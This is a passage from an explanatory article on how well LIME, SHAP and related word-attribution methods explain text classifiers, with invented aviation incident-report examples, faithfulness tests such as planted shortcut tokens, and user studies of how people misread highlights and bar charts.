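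Huang and Marques-Silva also compared the SHAP software's scores with exact Shapley values, using models small enough for the exact values to be calculated. The two almost never ranked features in the same order of importance. An analyst's SHAP chart can therefore be a poor approximation of the exact values, which would themselves have been misleading.

### What complete and linear methods cannot guarantee

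Bilodeau and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, examine whether users can infer a model's behavior from the scores. Their main theorem covers any method that, like SHAP, is linear and satisfies completeness (also called efficiency), the rule that the scores add up. If the range of possible models is moderately rich, as it is for neural networks, inferring the model's behavior from such a method can be no better than random guessing in the worst case.

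The theorem treats the user's inference as a test with a yes-or-no answer, such as whether a small increase in a feature would raise the output. In the worst case,

$$\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} \le 1.$$

A rule for reading the scores that catches 80% of the cases where the output would rise must then also give a false alarm in at least 80% of the cases where the output would not rise. This is no better than answering "yes" at random 80% of the time. The rule fails because models that behave differently near the report can have identical scores, as the two classifiers of "no smoke in cabin" did.

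The proof assumes inputs that vary continuously or take more than a few values. Word counts and TF-IDF values may meet this condition, but a feature that records only whether a word is present may not. The experiments used tables and images, not text. The theorem doesn't cover LIME, because LIME's scores do not generally add up to the prediction, but this is not evidence that LIME does better. Worst cases may also be rare among the classifiers that safety offices use.

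One reply is to drop the completeness requirement, which *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) calls overly restrictive. The paper keeps only linearity. It starts with very simple functions, whose explanations are easy to agree on, and adds up their explanations to explain a full model.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question and then querying the model repeatedly. If an analyst wants to know whether the fatigue label depends on "tired", they can replace that word with "rested" and run the classifier again. A few dozen such edits require far fewer model runs than LIME's 5,000 copies, and the edited reports can be complete sentences. The results cover only the edits someone thought to try, so word scores could still be useful for suggesting edits.

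### Scores from real reports

Li and Ting avoid altered copies altogether. Their method, DFAX, takes a set of real examples together with the classifier's predictions for them. For word $s$ in report $x$, its score is

$$I(x, s) = p_s(x \mid \text{predicted category}) - p_s(x \mid \text{all other categories}).$$

Each term estimates how common the word's value is among the reports in that group. "Tired" would score high for Duty Cycle if its value in this report were common among the reports the classifier labelled Duty Cycle and rare among the rest.

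DFAX was tested on ten datasets, including short film reviews. Each test replaced the words ranked most important with random values and measured how quickly the classifier's probability fell, with lower scores being better. DFAX scored 0.12 or 0.07, depending on the version, compared with 0.55 for SHAP and 0.70 for a random ranking. In one negative review, DFAX picked "bad", while a variant of LIME that uses real data picked "humor".

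That test suits DFAX unusually well because the film-review classifier was naive Bayes, which, like DFAX, scores each word separately by how typical its value is of each class. A transformer processes words in context, but DFAX would give "tired" the same score in "the captain was tired" and "the captain was not tired" if the word had the same value in both. DFAX also measures association, so if pilots who write "tired" often mention coffee, "coffee" could score high even if the word has no effect on the classifier's output.

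According to *Explainable AI needs formalization*, LIME and SHAP both give importance to suppressor variables, which have no statistical association with the category but help a model use other features. Suppose one airline prints the heading "fatigue" and a form number on every report. A classifier that counts "fatigue" as evidence for the Duty Cycle category could learn to subtract the same amount for the form number, which would cancel the heading's effect. SHAP would correctly give the form number a negative score, since the classifier uses it. A manager checking the classifier needs to know this, but a researcher looking for causes of fatigue would be wrong to conclude that the form protects pilots from it.

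## How to test whether an explanation matches the model

Researchers can't directly read which words a transformer used, so they test word scores indirectly. They can remove the highest-scoring words from the model's input and see how its output changes, or compare the highlighted words with those that people marked as evidence. They can also train a model to rely on a chosen cue and check whether the explanation highlights it.

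### Deleting the highest-scoring words

*Comprehensiveness* measures how far the model's output falls when a tester deletes the words with the highest scores. SHAP ranks "smoke" first in "no smoke in cabin". Deleting it lowers the invented classifier's output from 0.40 to 0.20, so the comprehensiveness for that one word is 0.20. The full measure repeats the deletion for the top two words, the top three and so on, and averages the drops. Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, write it as

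$$\text{comprehensiveness} = \frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{l=0}^{L}\bigl[f(x) - f(x_{-l})\bigr],$$

where $L$ is the number of scored words and $x_{-l}$ is the report without its $l$ highest-scoring words.

SHAP ranks the words in the smoke report "smoke", "cabin", "no". Removing them in that order changes the output from 0.40 to 0.20, then 0.10, then 0.10. A plot of these four outputs is the *deletion curve*, which should fall early if the ranking is faithful. The drops from the original output are 0, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.30, and their average, the comprehensiveness, is 0.20. This is the best score of the six possible orders, which average 0.07.

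*Sufficiency* uses the opposite operation. The tester keeps only the top words and measures how far the output falls below the original, so a lower number is better. The classifier outputs 0.80 with "smoke" alone and 0.90 with "smoke" and "cabin". Both exceed the 0.40 for the full report, and the average score is −0.15, which is excellent by the usual rule. Yet the output is so high only because "no" is missing, and an analyst who saw just the top two words would think the pilot had reported smoke.

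Both measures depend only on how the scores rank the words, so scores of 0.45, 0.10 and −0.25 get the same result as scores of 100, 2 and 1. A measure called *infidelity*, which Sarpong and Commey include in their survey, also checks the sizes of the scores by comparing the change in output they predict with the actual change. By SHAP's scores, deleting "no" should raise the output by 0.25, but the actual rise is 0.50. Deleting "smoke" should lower it by 0.45, but the actual fall is 0.20. SHAP's ranking won the deletion test, but its scores are wrong by a factor of about two for single deletions.

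Results from different papers are hard to compare because researchers delete different amounts of text. Zhou and Shah remove one word at a time until none are left. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) keeps between 5% and 50% of the tokens when it measures sufficiency. In a 400-word narrative, even 5% is 20 words, twice as many as LIME shows by default, so that sufficiency score would be little help in judging the few words an analyst sees.

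### Why methods that delete words do well on deletion tests

The simplest explanation method deletes each word in turn and scores it by how much the output changes. Zhou and Shah proved that no method can beat it on two common tests. The first test deletes the top-ranked word and records whether the predicted category changes. The second compares the ranking of the scores with the ranking of the output changes from single deletions. No method can do better because single-word deletion takes its scores from the same deletions that the tests use.

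Zhou and Shah then asked why someone who trusts a test shouldn't search directly for the explanation that scores best on it. For a RoBERTa classifier of film reviews, they searched for the ranking of words with the largest difference between comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Their search reached a comprehensiveness of 0.740, compared with 0.682 for LIME, 0.612 for SHAP, 0.509 for single-word deletion and 0.218 for a random ranking. Single-word deletion did poorly because this test removes many words together.

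They don't regard the search as cheating, because they found no strong evidence that it exploited oddities of the classifier, and it also did well on tests with known answers. But they point out that anyone can invent a test on which a given method will score best, and they recommend judging explanations by their usefulness in a real task. For a safety office, a high comprehensiveness score shows that the ranking predicts how the classifier's output changes when words are missing. It is weak evidence for anything else, because LIME and SHAP also compute their scores from texts with missing words.

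Deletion tests also produce broken sentences, which have the problems described in the previous section. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) therefore sets two conditions for a faithful explanation. The scores must predict the effects of specified changes to the input, and the model must have been trained on inputs changed in that way. An ordinary classifier fails the second condition for texts with half their words missing. A developer could meet it by including partly masked narratives in the training data, though that produces a different classifier.

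An audit from November 2026 gives an idea of how much the broken text matters. Delaunay (2026), in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, studied language models that return a probability for each of a fixed set of options instead of writing text, which is also how a safety report classifier works. One task was to decide whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it or does neither. These are the comprehensiveness scores for the smallest model on that task:

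| How the test removes words | Single-word deletion | LIME | KernelSHAP | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes them | 0.591 | 0.663 | 0.658 | 0.195 |
| Replaces them with a mask | 0.526 | 0.577 | 0.584 | 0.297 |

LIME is slightly ahead of KernelSHAP with deletion and slightly behind with masks, so neither has a real lead. In the random column, masking words lowers the output by 0.297, although most of those words presumably matter little, so much of the drop in the second row comes from the masks themselves. LIME's advantage over a random order shrinks from 0.47 with deletion to 0.28 with masks. A comprehensiveness score is therefore almost impossible to interpret without the score for a random order.

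One way around the problem of broken text is to retrain the model on masked text, so that the masks are no longer unfamiliar input. Sarpong and Commey describe ROAR ("remove and retrain"), which masks the highest-scoring features throughout the dataset, trains a new model on what is left and checks whether accuracy falls further than after random masking. But every measurement needs a full round of training, and the new model can switch to a redundant cue, such as "exhausted" in place of "tired". It would then lose hardly any accuracy, and the test would wrongly suggest that "tired" had not mattered to the original model.

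A check that takes less work is to replace the model's weights with random numbers and generate the explanation again. If the explanation hardly changes, it can't reflect what the model learned. Some methods for explaining image models have failed this check. LIME and SHAP should nearly always pass, because they calculate their scores from the model's outputs alone and random weights change those outputs. Passing is therefore little evidence that their rankings are right.

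### Planting a shortcut

If testers decide in advance what the model will rely on, they can check the explanation's scores against a known answer. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) introduced this test for text classifiers in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* after noticing that explanation methods could contradict one another about a single word. In one film review, one method gave "eastwood" the highest score of any word and LIME gave it the lowest, and a developer could not have told which was right.

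They took copies of real texts, inserted artificial tokens that occurred nowhere else, and labeled each copy by its tokens alone. Adding the copies made each training set 20% larger. In the simplest version, one token means label 0 and another means label 1. In a harder version, the token counts only if a second one is also present. In the third, the order of two tokens decides the label, just as "Memphis to Little Rock" and "Little Rock to Memphis" are different flights.

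Bastings and colleagues then checked that the models had learned the shortcut. On new texts containing the tokens, BERT was right at least 99.7% of the time, while a BERT trained only on the original texts was right 50% of the time. The tokens must therefore have determined the label. On ordinary texts, the models with the shortcut lost at most 0.6 percentage points of accuracy on average, so a normal accuracy test would not have revealed it.

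The final step is to check where the explanation ranks the planted tokens. If there are k planted tokens, *precision* is the share of the k top-ranked words that are planted tokens. *Mean rank* is how far down the list a reader has to go to find them all. Bastings and colleagues tested LIME and three families of gradient-based methods, but not SHAP. Some of the most popular configurations did badly even on simple shortcuts, while a method that others had dismissed as too simplistic worked very well for BERT. Details such as the choice of baseline could change a method's result considerably, so a good result for one configuration doesn't show that another is reliable.

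Delaunay's audit includes a newer test of this kind that does cover SHAP. The planted rule was an instruction in the prompt, for example to class a routine medical note as an emergency if it contained "velvet" or "cobalt". Delaunay tested four models, kept only the cases in which the output followed the instruction, and measured precision.

| Rule | Single-word deletion | LIME | KernelSHAP | Random order |
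|---|---|---|---|---|
| One code word | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Either of two code words is enough | 0.71 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Any of three is enough | 0.64 | 0.57 | 1.00 | 0.41 |
| Two code words are needed together | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.23 |

All three methods find a single code word every time. Single-word deletion is less reliable when code words are redundant, as it was with "tired" and "exhausted" in the previous section, and LIME is probably less reliable for a related reason. If any one of three code words is enough to determine the output, deleting one changes the output only in copies that have also lost the other two. That is about one copy in four if half the words are missing, but one in a hundred if a tenth are missing, and LIME gives more weight to copies with fewer missing words. KernelSHAP also gives a lot of weight to nearly empty copies, in which a single code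 word can change the output.

Incident reports probably contain redundant cues too, so KernelSHAP's result is promising. But the evidence is thin, because each row is based on fewer than 30 results. The erratic scores for random orders also suggest that the notes were few and similar. And a model that follows an instruction may behave differently from a classifier that learned its behavior in training.

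### An airport-code test for incident reports

An airline or researcher could run the original version of the test on a safety report classifier. For the Duty Cycle category it might go like this:

1. Invent two airport codes, such as KQXA and KQXB, that appear nowhere in the data.
2. Copy a random fifth of the training reports. Insert KQXA into half of the copies and label them Duty Cycle. Insert KQXB into the other half and label them as not Duty Cycle. Ignore what the narratives say, and add the copies to the original data.
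3. Train one classifier on the enlarged data and a second, of the same design, on the original data.
4. Prepare new reports with the codes in them, half with each code, and run both classifiers. The first should be right nearly every time and the second about half the time. If not, the test has failed and the word scores will prove nothing.
5. Explain the first classifier's predictions for these reports. Record how often the code comes first, and its average rank.

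Labelling the copies without regard to their content leaves the code as the only useful cue. If the code were inserted only into reports that are already about fatigue, which is how a real shortcut would arise, the classifier could still use "tired", and nobody would know which cue it relied on.

Bastings and colleagues added their artificial tokens to the model's vocabulary. An aviation test should instead let the tokenizer split the invented codes, as it would split many real ones, to check whether the explanation still identifies a code when its score is divided among fragments. Varying the code's position would also reveal any position bias. The correct score for a code beyond the classifier's input limit is zero.

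Running the same set-up with deletion and with masks, or with 500 copies and with 5,000, shows which LIME or SHAP settings find the code most reliably for this classifier and reports of this length.

A pass means the method can find a strong, single-word shortcut. Real shortcuts are usually weaker. For example, 80% of the reports containing an airport's code might be about fatigue. The classifier would then combine the code with other words, so there would be no correct rank to check the explanation against. The test also uses a specially trained version of the classifier, so it can't show that the one in use is free of shortcuts.

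### Comparing highlights with words that people marked

Some datasets include words or passages that people marked as evidence for each label, and researchers score an explanation by how much it overlaps with them. Specialists have already marked such passages in aviation narratives for Hinson and colleagues. If all the words in a narrative were ranked at random, about 6% of the top-ranked words would fall inside a typical marked passage, and a plausible explanation should do far better.

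Overlap with the marked passage measures plausibility, so a faithful explanation of a classifier that relied on an airport code would score zero. A low overlap can mean a bad explanation or a bad classifier. Deleting the passage helps show which. If the classifier's output barely changes, the classifier probably wasn't using the passage, and the explanation correctly omitted it.

Methods can rank differently on faithfulness and on agreement with people. In Delaunay's audit, single-word deletion had the lowest comprehensiveness of the three methods on the sentence pairs, but it agreed best with people. At least two of three annotators had marked 59% of its top words, compared with 58% for LIME and 57% for KernelSHAP. The differences are small, but they don't support using human agreement in place of a faithfulness test.

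Islam and Surdeanu (2026), in *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*, used word labels to compare SHAP and LIME with a model built to produce its own explanations. Their system classifies chatbot requests as safe or unsafe and labels the words that make a request unsafe. They ran SHAP and LIME on ordinary classifiers trained for the same task. On one dataset, SHAP's F1 against the word labels was 41 to 46, depending on classifier size, and LIME's was 31 to 32. Their system scored 77 to 80 at the same two sizes. They conclude that post-hoc methods are less effective.

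The comparison favoured Islam and Surdeanu's system, however, because they trained it on word labels from GPT-4o-mini, the language model that also wrote the labels used for scoring. SHAP and LIME had only a cut-off score tuned to GPT-4o-mini's labels. One human expert labelled 50 requests from each dataset and agreed moderately with GPT-4o-mini (a kappa of 0.44 to 0.55). They often differed because the expert marked "kill someone" where GPT-4o-mini had marked "kill". On the same dataset, the larger version of the system scored 66 against the expert's labels, compared with 80 against GPT-4o-mini's.

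Even the corrected comparison would not show that SHAP was unfaithful, because SHAP might have scored low by accurately describing a classifier that used other words. Islam and Surdeanu tested the faithfulness of their own system's highlights by masking them. Masking the top three words lowered the smaller version's F1 for detecting unsafe requests from 86.5 to 40.4, but they give no figure for masking three random words. Masking "kill" may also turn an unsafe request into a harmless one, and any competent classifier would then change its answer, whatever it had relied on before.

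### Changing features inside the model

Researchers can also change a model's internal activity without changing the text. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, from October 2026, did this with GPT-2 Small, an early language model. A sparse autoencoder split the activity in one of the model's layers into thousands of features, and a simple classifier used them to judge whether film reviews were positive. The researchers computed SHAP scores for the features. They then strengthened 116 of the features one at a time and measured how this changed the language model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word.

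SHAP's scores weakly predicted the size of these changes (correlation 0.26) but not their direction (correlation −0.05, indistinguishable from zero).

Part of this failure comes from the study's design. SHAP explained the simple classifier, but the researchers measured the effects on the language model, which may use the features differently. They also averaged each feature's SHAP scores over 2,000 reviews. For a linear classifier, that average is the feature's weight multiplied by the difference between its mean in those reviews and its mean in 100 background reviews. Both sets come from the same collection, so the sign of the difference is largely chance. We would therefore expect a near-zero result for direction even if SHAP described the classifier perfectly. The classifier's plain weights, which avoid this problem, correlated at 0.41 with the direction of the changes.

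The scores for individual reviews are closer to what an analyst sees. In a separate test that switched features off, these scores correlated positively with the direction of the effect, but only at about 0.1. The researchers also tested SHAP on sentences they had edited. It identified the changed features fairly well when they added a clause expressing a sentiment, scoring 0.79 on a scale where 0.5 is chance, but scored only 0.52 when they deleted the one emotional word from a sentence.

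These figures apply only loosely to word scores. An analyst can test a word score by deleting the word and rerunning the classifier, so the explanation and the check concern the same model. The study also covers only one small model, one layer and one task. Its most useful lesson for testing word scores is to check their direction separately from their size. If an explanation correctly ranks "rest" as important but gets its sign wrong, an analyst would read evidence for fatigue as evidence against it.

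### What an explanation report should state

An analyst can't tell from a chart of word scores how it was made or how well the method did on any of these tests. In July 2026, Sarpong and Commey proposed a ten-item checklist for studies that use such scores. It isn't an agreed standard, but most of it would fit on one page for a safety report classifier. The entries below are invented.

| Item | Example for a Duty Cycle classifier |
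|---|---|
| Model and output | Version 3, trained on ASRS reports to 2025; scores in log-odds |
| Unit and display | Whole words, with fragments added together; ten largest scores shown with their signs |
| Baseline | The same report with every word masked; probability 0.08 |
| Masking rule | One mask for each hidden token; text beyond the input limit removed first |
| Sampling | KernelSHAP with 5,000 copies; seeds 1 to 5 |
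| Guarantees | Scores add up to the difference from the baseline |
| Stability | Same top three words with all five seeds; same top word after spelling corrections in 46 of 50 reports |
| Random-weights check | Scores change completely |
| Faithfulness tests | Planted airport code ranked first in 188 of 200 reports; comprehensiveness 0.31, against 0.06 for a random order |
| Known weaknesses | Words with the same meaning share credit; masked text differs from real reports |

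The sample count and the seeds need to be reported together because the ranking depends on the seed when the sample is small. Delaunay compared rankings from smaller samples with rankings from 1,024 copies on ten short texts. On the task with several options, the correlation was 0.62 for LIME and 0.67 for KernelSHAP with 128 copies. With 512 copies, it was 0.79 and 0.84, so words could still change rank. A 400-word narrative has many more words to rank, so it would need a larger sample for the same stability.

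Sarpong and Commey ask for at least one measure of faithfulness and one of stability, because a method can do well on one and badly on the other. A program that always highlighted the first word of a report, whatever the classifier relied on, would be perfectly stable. They also cite research in which the method that ranked first on one faithfulness measure often ranked last on another, so an office that runs several tests should report all the results, including the poor ones.

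Most entries are the same for every explanation of a given classifier, so an office can write them once. The baseline probability and the agreement between seeds vary by report and belong next to the chart. The test results apply only to the version of the classifier that the office tested, so retraining it on new reports means running the tests again.

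## How analysts can misread accurate word scores

Even if a safety office's word scores pass all these tests, analysts can draw wrong conclusions from them. The scores describe the classifier, whereas an analyst usually wants to know what happened on the flight and why.

### Cues for the classifier and causes of the event

Suppose a severity classifier gives the word "trucks" a high score because reports that mention fire trucks usually describe serious events. The trucks came because of the emergency and did not cause it. Pilots write their narratives afterwards, so the text includes causes, consequences and background details, and a classifier can use any of them to predict the label. Deleting "trucks" from the report would lower the predicted severity, but the event would have been no less serious without the trucks.

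Sarpong and Commey say that confusing attribution with causal effect is a major source of misinterpretation in high-stakes fields. Scores support causal conclusions only if certain assumptions about how the data arose hold. Researchers rarely state these assumptions, and real data satisfy them even less often.

Negative scores are especially easy to misread. *cc-Shapley* (2026) argues that interpreting Shapley values unambiguously requires causal knowledge. It illustrates this with a suppressor variable, like the form number that cancelled an airline's "fatigue" heading. In its example, the suppression arises because one feature has two separate causes. An invented aviation version has reports on 1,000 approaches, of which 100 were unstable, 100 had a vehicle on the runway, and 10 of those had both problems. All 190 affected approaches ended in a go-around, and no others did. Vehicles are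 unrelated to stability here, since 10% of approaches are unstable with or without one.

A classifier estimates the probability that an approach was unstable from the words "go-around" and "vehicle". For a report with both words, the correct estimate is 0.10, which is also the average over all reports. If SHAP fills in missing words by averaging over real reports, "go-around" scores +0.21 and "vehicle" scores −0.21. "Vehicle" lowers the probability because a vehicle on the runway is another possible reason for the go-around. Both scores are accurate, but a researcher could wrongly conclude that vehicles on the runway make approaches more stable.

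A negative score can also mean that something really makes the outcome less likely, so an analyst can't tell from the sign alone why a score is negative. *cc-Shapley* builds causal knowledge into the calculation. For incident reports, that knowledge would have to come from people who understand flying.

Voluntary reporting can create the same illusion before anyone trains a model. If crews report only the 190 go-arounds, 10% of the reports with a vehicle involve an unstable approach, compared with 100% of those without one.

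### Charts of reports read as rankings of hazards

It is tempting to treat a chart of average SHAP values, which ranks cues in a collection of reports, as a ranking of hazards. If every report of a hazard contains word $w$, and no other report does, the length of the word's bar is

$$I_w = s_w \times \frac{E_w\,r_w}{N},$$

where $s_w$ is the average size of its score in those reports, $E_w$ is the number of events, $r_w$ is the share of events that somebody reports, and $N$ is the number of reports in the collection.

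If crews report 5% of a year's 1,000 unstable approaches and 60% of its 200 laser strikes, they file 50 reports of unstable approaches and 120 of laser strikes. In a collection of 1,000 reports, with a score of 0.40 for both "unstable" and "laser", the bars are 0.020 and 0.048 long. The bar for "laser" is more than twice as long, although unstable approaches are five times as common. A campaign that encouraged crews to report laser strikes would lengthen that bar further, even if the number of strikes stayed the same.

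To estimate the number of events from the chart, an analyst would need to know what share of events gets reported, which nobody knows for a voluntary system. The FAA notes that awareness of ASRS, the motivation to report and the perceived severity of an incident all affect whether someone files a report. It therefore advises that ASRS data should generally not be used to work out distributions or trends. According to the National Research Council's *An Assessment of NASA's National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service* (2009), statistically valid conclusions about a population require probability sampling, in which members of the population are selected at random. Calculating a rate would also require the number of flights, which the reports do not contain.

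The FAA considers ASRS reports very effective for identifying hazards and accident precursors that deserve further analysis. A surprising word near the top of a SHAP chart can also help identify them if an analyst reads the reports that contain it.

### What the reporter left out

LIME and SHAP can only score words that are in the report. If the Little Rock pilot had not mentioned the 13-hour day, neither method could have highlighted it, but the crew would still have been tired. A lack of highlighted fatigue words is therefore only weak evidence that a crew was rested.

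Reporters may omit or distort facts. The FAA says some may try to minimise their culpability, although it considers this increasingly rare. It also points out that even senior pilots' estimates of how far an aircraft dropped in turbulence often differ considerably from the flight recorder's figures. If a classifier relies on "500 feet" in such a report, a faithful explanation will highlight those words even if the figure is wrong.

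Highlighting can also draw attention away from other words in the report. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), a systematic review of mostly image studies, reports that when highlighting misses an important feature, people may miss it too. This is a particular risk in a long narrative, where an analyst in a hurry may read only the highlighted words.

### Familiar words look like good reasons

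An explanation can highlight relevant words even when the classifier has chosen the wrong category, as happened with "pitocin" in the hospital study. If a classifier wrongly assigns a report to Duty Cycle because it says the crew "had a full 13 hours of rest", a bar chart that correctly lists "13", "hours" and "rest" looks like strong evidence of fatigue.

*Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (2024) describes a related tendency, explanation confirmation bias, in which people think well of an explanation if it highlights the words they would have highlighted themselves. The researchers noticed this bias in themselves when they tried out their explanations before the study. The systematic review reports that people also tend to infer that the AI is correct when the highlighted areas look informative. They do not always notice when a model has relied on something improper, such as a caption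 in an image.

Expertise may not protect an analyst from misreading accurate word scores. A former captain can recognise more words as relevant than a layperson and more easily think of a story that connects them to the predicted category.

### How people read coloured words

In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) tested whether people correctly perceive the scores that highlighting displays. They showed 50 crowdworkers 150 sentences from online reviews, with each word shaded in a random intensity of red. Participants rated how important they thought one word in each sentence was to the model, on a scale from 1 to 7. Because the shading was random, a word's score was not systematically related to properties such as its length, so those properties should not have affected the ratings.

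Shading had by far the largest effect on the 7,500 ratings, but ratings also rose with word length up to about eight letters and then fell. The same shade received lower ratings in a longer sentence, and ratings drifted upwards over the course of the experiment. Words with strong positive or negative meanings received higher ratings, which suggests that participants partly rated how important the word would have been to them instead of answering the question they were asked. One participant gave a strongly shaded full stop a rating of only 3 because they could not see why it would matter.

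Schuff and colleagues repeated the experiment in German with 25 people and a fact-checking task. The effects of word length, sentence length and order appeared again. Participants also gave higher ratings to words in capitals. A third study, with 60 new participants and real scores from a gradient-based method, again showed the effect of word length.

Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023) reported a newer replication in *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, using 150 sentences from Wikipedia. They analysed ratings from 64 people who saw random scores and 36 who saw SHAP values. Word length, order and capitals again affected the ratings, but this time sentence length did not.

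They also found that neighbouring words affect how important a word seems. With random scores, a word's rating shifted toward the shade of the word on its left if both belonged to the same phrase. For example, a strongly shaded "New" made a moderately shaded "York" seem more important. Neighbours from outside the phrase had the opposite effect, so a strongly shaded one made the word seem less important. With SHAP values, both kinds of effect appeared again, but they came from the word on the right within a phrase.

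Incident narratives are full of phrases such as "wake turbulence" and "flight director", and an analyst could easily misjudge how much each word in them contributed. "RA" might seem less important because it is short, but more important because it is in capitals. These distortions are small compared with the effect of the shading, so they would rarely make a pale word look like the most important one. They are more likely to affect comparisons between words with similar scores. All the participants were laypeople, and experience with incident reports might weaken some of these effects but strengthen the influence of the reader's own opinion.

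### How people read bar charts

Bar charts can also mislead through their scale. According to *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods* (2023), a user study of LIME and SHAP, SHAP draws long bars even when every feature contributes little, because the scale adjusts to the data. A score of 0.02 in one report can look as large as 0.40 in another.

Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, asked 200 people in the UK to interpret explanations of simple disease-risk models. The explanations were perfectly faithful because they were taken directly from the models. One was a bar chart that showed each feature's overall importance without a positive or negative sign, similar to a chart of average absolute SHAP values. About 68% of participants correctly judged a statement that the chart could confirm or refute, such as one about which feature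 was most important.

They did much worse on a statement that the chart could not confirm or refute, such as the claim that a higher body mass index would raise the predicted risk. The correct answer was "cannot infer", because the bars do not show whether a feature raises or lowers the risk. Only 39% of people recognised the limits of a written what-if explanation, and even fewer recognised this limit of the bar chart. Those who misread the chart were also more confident than those who read it correctly.

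Professional data scientists make similar mistakes. For *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues planted errors in a dataset on income and watched 11 data scientists explore a model trained on it. Five used SHAP and six used a generalized additive model, a type of model whose workings people can plot directly. For one of the errors, the researchers changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, which made the model's predictions jump at that age. The charts showed the jump accurately, but only four of the 11 questioned it. One SHAP user concluded "All's good!" after running a statistical test that found the same pattern in the altered data.

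On average, the participants noticed 2.5 of the six problems, yet they rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7. Some trusted SHAP because it was popular and publicly available.

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience, again divided between the two tools. Only 5.6% could accurately describe what the score axis meant in a chart for a single prediction, and 1.9% in a whole-model chart. About half completely misunderstood the axis. Roughly half the sample saw charts with feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared most important. They had less confidence in the model but were no less willing to deploy it and no more likely to voice suspicions. More experienced participants read the charts more accurately and were more cautious about deployment.

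A newer experiment, *Interpretability Gone Bad* (Kaur, Conrad and colleagues, 2024), gave 119 practitioners five multiple-choice questions about a dataset and a model, and compared those who had such tools with those who did not. Those without the tools got 59% right and took about 20 minutes, while those with SHAP got 42% right in under five minutes. The gap in scores is less than one question out of five, and it depends partly on the wrong answers offered, some of which the researchers designed to match a quick first impression of the chart. The difference in time is harder to dismiss, and it suggests that people with a chart stopped looking once they had a plausible answer.

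### How accurate an explanation has to be

If people misread accurate explanations, small improvements in accuracy may make little difference to what they learn. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), Baer, Zhang and colleagues tested this with 200 people, all with at least a bachelor's degree. The task used time series, so the results are indirect evidence about text.

Participants saw a wavy line with a coloured band over part of it and predicted whether a simulated AI would label it Class A or Class B. The correct label depended on whether a certain short stretch contained a peak or a valley. The line had many other peaks and valleys, so participants needed the band to find the right one. They practised on 20 lines, learning the AI's answer after each, then predicted 20 more without feedback.

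Each person saw bands with one of four levels of correctness, defined as how much of the band covered the stretch that decided the class. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| Correctness of explanation | Average accuracy | People who named the right rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Accuracy was clearly lower when explanations were 70% or 55% correct than when they were 100% correct. Lowering correctness from 70% to 55% made no meaningful difference, presumably because most people were already close to guessing. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. The estimated loss in accuracy was 6.6 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a loss of 14.8 points to a gain of 1.7, so a safety office can't conclude from this study that an 85% correct explanation is good enough.

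Individual results varied widely around the averages. With fully correct explanations, 23 of the 51 participants predicted at least 16 of the 20 test cases correctly, while many others stayed near chance. When the explanations were 70% or 55% correct, nobody reached 16. Less accurate explanations mainly reduced the number of people who worked out how to predict the AI.

Participants who predicted well did not always describe the rule correctly. Of the 23 successful participants, 12 named the peaks or valleys, nine described something else, such as a trend, and two reported no pattern. Some may have understood the rule without being able to describe it. Across the whole study, 23 people described only the coloured band and not the line beneath it.

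People were also poor judges of their own understanding. When explanations were 70% correct, 40% of people agreed that they understood how the AI worked, and 37% agreed when explanations were 55% correct, although hardly anyone could predict it. Their ratings were related to their actual accuracy only when explanations were fully correct, and then only weakly to moderately. Asking analysts in a questionnaire whether they understand a classifier would therefore reveal little about whether they do.

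Baer and colleagues deliberately chose a task in which prior knowledge was useless. Analysts know what "tired" means, which could help them guess a classifier's rule but could also lead them to assume a sensible rule that the classifier doesn't follow. The simulated AI always gave the right answer for the right reason, so the study can't show whether people would recognise a shortcut. It also had no group without explanations. Its percentages measure overlap with a known answer and can't be converted into the comprehensiveness scores that a safety office might obtain.

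### Remedies that researchers have tested

Changing the display can remove some distortions. In their third study, Schuff and colleagues replaced the shading with a fixed-width bar for each word, which eliminated the effect of word length. They also adjusted the colours to offset the errors their statistical model predicted. This removed the drift over the course of the experiment but produced a new distortion related to word length. Most of the other effects remained under both displays.

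Bars may also frustrate analysts and take more effort to use. In *User Perception of Attention Visualizations* (2025), a study of medical documents, participants reported the most frustration and effort when the length of a bar showed a word's importance. They rated highlighted words about 3 out of 5 for helpfulness at best.

Evidence on training is weaker, because none of these studies compared trained people with untrained ones. Kaur and colleagues gave everyone in the 2020 survey access to a tutorial on their tool, and few could explain the score axis afterwards. Practice with feedback looks more promising. In Baer and colleagues' study, only the group with fully correct explanations became reliably better than chance, which it did by the seventh practice case. An office could train analysts similarly by having them predict the classifier's output from the highlighted words and then showing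 them the answer. Interactive tools did not help in the 2024 experiment, where people who used them got 41–42% of the answers right and found the work harder than people with static charts did.

Users often ask for more text. In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), a study of fake-review detection, most participants judged word highlighting negatively. They suggested highlighting fewer words and adding notes on why each one mattered. But SHAP only calculates how much a word mattered, so a person or language model writing the notes would have to guess why, and a convincing guess could make a cue look like a cause.

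A safer note would state the explanation's limits, as Xuan and colleagues recommend. For a Duty Cycle prediction, it might read: "These words raised the classifier's score. They do not show what caused the event, and the report may omit important facts." None of these studies tested such a warning. In Xuan and colleagues' study, people read too much into the bars even though a caption stated that they showed each feature's importance "according to Model D". But the caption did not mention what the chart left out.

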